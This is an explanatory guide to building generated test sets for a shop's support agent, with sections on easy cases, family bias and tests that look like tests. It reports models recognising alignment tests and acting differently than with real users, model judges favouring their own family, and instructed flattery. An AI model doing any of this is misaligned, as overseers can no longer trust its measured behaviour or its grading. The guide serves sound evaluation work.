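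A quick check would have missed the remaining faults in DROP. The researchers had first looked at 16 questions, and all of them were valid. That result is consistent with a fault rate of up to 17%. The researchers had also been revising their instructions to do well on these small samples, which made a perfect result more likely.

The researchers didn't trust models to answer the generated questions either, so they paid people $1,744 for 1,242 answers. They kept a question only if at least two of three people agreed. With three answers per question, checking cost about $4 per question, which can be far more than the cost of writing one.

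The shop can avoid some of this work by using code to create an order record and apply the refund policy to it, so that the model writes only the customer's message. The expected answer will be correct as long as the code is correct and the message doesn't change the facts. Someone has to check the expected answer when code can't determine the outcome.

### Cases that are too easy

Gill and colleagues then tested five models on the valid generated questions and on questions people had written for the original tests. The CondaQA figures are the percentage of correct answers. The DROP figures measure, out of 100, how closely the words of each answer match the reference.

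| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP. The ranking of the models stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first and Llama fell from first to third.

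Chance may explain some of the changes on CondaQA. Its questions come in groups, and judging from the published percentages, each version had only about 44 complete groups. Requiring two people to agree on an answer may also have removed some of the harder generated questions. Still, the large, consistent gap on DROP is strong evidence that valid questions can be much easier than the ones they are meant to replace.

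One likely reason is that the model followed the guidelines closely and kept its questions simple, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely. On CondaQA, the human-written questions were also significantly longer than the model's.

People who review cases may not notice this problem. Sixteen language researchers judged whether human-written or generated material better met the guidelines, and they chose the generated material more often in five of six categories, though usually by a small margin. *Looks good on paper* reports a similar contrast for university exams. When 109 lecturers selected questions for a mock exam, 45% of their choices were model-written, but the generated questions measured less well.

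Easy cases also leave few discordant results, so a real difference between two versions on harder requests may never appear.

When a model plays the user, the difficulty of the test depends on how well it plays that role. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become more and more cheerful during a conversation, then had four other models hold conversations meant to reveal this. With most of these testers, the instructed model scored about 6 points higher for the behaviour than the normal model, on a 10-point scale. With GPT-5 as the tester, the difference was only 1 point. A low rate of bad behaviour may therefore mean that the tester was ineffective.

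### Preference for related models

A model may score higher on cases written by a related model, because the two share knowledge, phrasing and mistakes. Gill and colleagues included models from several families because earlier research had found that models scored too well on tasks they had generated themselves.

The paper's results are mixed on whether models do better on questions written by a model from their own family. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, gained only 3 points on the generated version of CondaQA. The three OpenAI models gained an average of 9 points on it, and the two other models averaged 3. On DROP, both groups gained about 21. Five models are too few to establish a family advantage on CondaQA or to rule one out on DROP.

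A judge may favour models from its own family. When GPT-5 judged Petri transcripts, it rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, but it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. GPT-5 also seemed better than other auditors at eliciting bad behaviour from Claude Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the evidence of family bias among judges as slight. To limit this bias, the company used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the results across all 25 combinations.

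This risk matters at the shop if versions A and B use models from different companies, because test cases written by a model from B's family could give B an undeserved lead. The team can generate the cases with a model from a third company, or use two generators and check whether the same version scores higher on both sets of cases.

### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and generated conversations often contain clues that they are tests. Anthropic compared Petri's simulated users with people in a public collection of chats. The simulated users asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often, even though they were told to write in lower case with imperfect spelling. Some messages also had dates from 2024, which newer models could recognise as past.

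Evaluation awareness can increase as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks it over part of o3's training, before any safety training. During that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model was responding to something about the alignment scenarios.

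Models can recognize any artificial scenario as a test, whether a person or a model wrote it. They seem to think about being tested far less often in real use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of replies. That category is broader than evaluation awareness, and the models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. It may wrongly infer that the test rewards obeying a harmful instruction. In several of OpenAI's tests, reasoning about rewards and oversight became more common during training, but the rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose.

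Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make the scenarios more realistic. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if any part is implausible. Researchers also added details such as specific names and locations to the seed instructions, so that the auditor had less to invent. For Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated awareness by a median of 37%, the revised instructions by 22%, and both together by 47%.

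These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. As a side effect, the changes also made opportunities to misbehave appear later and among more routine material, and some models missed them. Those models got the same score as models that noticed an opportunity and didn't take it.

Test awareness can also distort rankings, because models differ in how often they recognise tests. Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested much less often than recent Claude models did. If awareness makes a model more careful, the comparison would favour Claude.

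The risk is probably greatest in the shop's simulated attacks. An agent that recognises a staged attempt to steal an address may refuse it but be fooled by a more natural one. An ordinary refund request gives the agent less reason to behave differently, although unusually clear messages from simulated customers could make the test too easy.

### When generated and real cases agree

Some comparisons are more encouraging than the CondaQA result. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure how often four Claude models favoured themselves when asked to judge neutrally. Bloom ranked the models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation. A random ordering would match only 1 time in 24, but the two tests were closely related because the researchers had given Bloom examples that imitated the earlier one.

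The models' ranking also depended partly on Bloom's settings. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much the evaluating model reasoned, three models moved considerably in the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration.

Petri's ranking of models also closely matched the one based on real WildChat messages. To check whether their WildChat ranking depended on the judge, Sheahan and Carroll replaced the judge with one that used o3, and only 5 of the 105 pairs among their 15 models changed order. But both judges came from OpenAI, so this check doesn't rule out a shared preference for OpenAI's models.

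Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on faults they had created deliberately. They gave models instructions that produced ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and compared these models with the same models without the instructions. Bloom detected the difference for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed about as often.

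These results support using generated cases to look for a specified fault or a large difference between systems. They provide little evidence that generated cases can distinguish two consecutive versions of a support agent, which may differ by only a few points. To measure a difference that small, the team needs real cases, or at least evidence that its generated cases give similar results.

### Safeguards for a generated set

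The team can reduce most of these risks by giving the model a narrow task. Rudd and colleagues suggest having a model generate more cases from ones that people have written or checked. Real requests also provide topics and phrasing that a model might not invent. However, the generated cases will stay close to the originals, so this method can't reveal what the original collection lacks.

*AI Evals* recommends choosing the dimensions along which cases will vary before generating any. The shop's team might choose four types of request, three moods, two histories (a first contact or a follow-up) and two policy situations (the agent should agree or refuse). That makes 48 combinations. The guide advises writing 20 combinations by hand to become familiar with the range. A model can then generate more combinations and, in a separate request, write a customer's message for each one. Using separate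 requests reduces repetitive phrasing.

The team can also have code list all 48 combinations and then remove the impossible ones. This covers unusual combinations that a model would probably leave out, though a model's suggestions tend to be more realistic. Either way, the set covers only the dimensions someone thought of, so no combination will include "customer has two accounts" if nobody lists it.

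People should review every case in a set this small. At three minutes per case, 48 cases take less than two and a half hours, while 1,000 would take 50 hours. The reviewer checks that a customer could plausibly send the message, that the expected outcome follows the shop's policy, and that the case has only one reasonable interpretation. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* describes another useful test that asks a model for the best and worst possible responses to each question. If the model can't produce both, the question is often confusing or mislabelled. The shop's team can adapt this by giving the grader one good and one bad transcript and checking that it passes only the good one.

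Because reviewers can't reliably judge difficulty, the team should also run the set on an old version with a known fault. If that version passes everything, the cases are too easy or test the wrong things. Bloom's experiment with deliberate faults was a larger test of the same kind.

Software can find near-duplicates by comparing the meaning of messages, but a person should decide which to remove. Two refund requests may differ only in the purchase date but test opposite decisions, because one date is inside the return period and the other is outside it.

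Each case also needs a label that records whether it came from a customer, a person on the team or a model. For generated cases, the label should include the model, its instructions and any real case it started from. The team can then see if one version of the agent does unusually well on cases from a related model. Gupta and colleagues similarly advise reporting Bloom's results with the configuration that produced them.

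The labels let the team report results on generated cases separately from results on real ones. Once real conversations arrive, the team can compare the two on the same type of request. If the agent passes 95% of generated cancellations but only 80% of a reasonably large sample of real ones, the generated cases are probably too easy, and the team should replace them with real ones. It can keep the generated cases that test something real traffic can't, such as the parcel that is both lost and delivered, or the pair of requests that differ only in the customer's mood.
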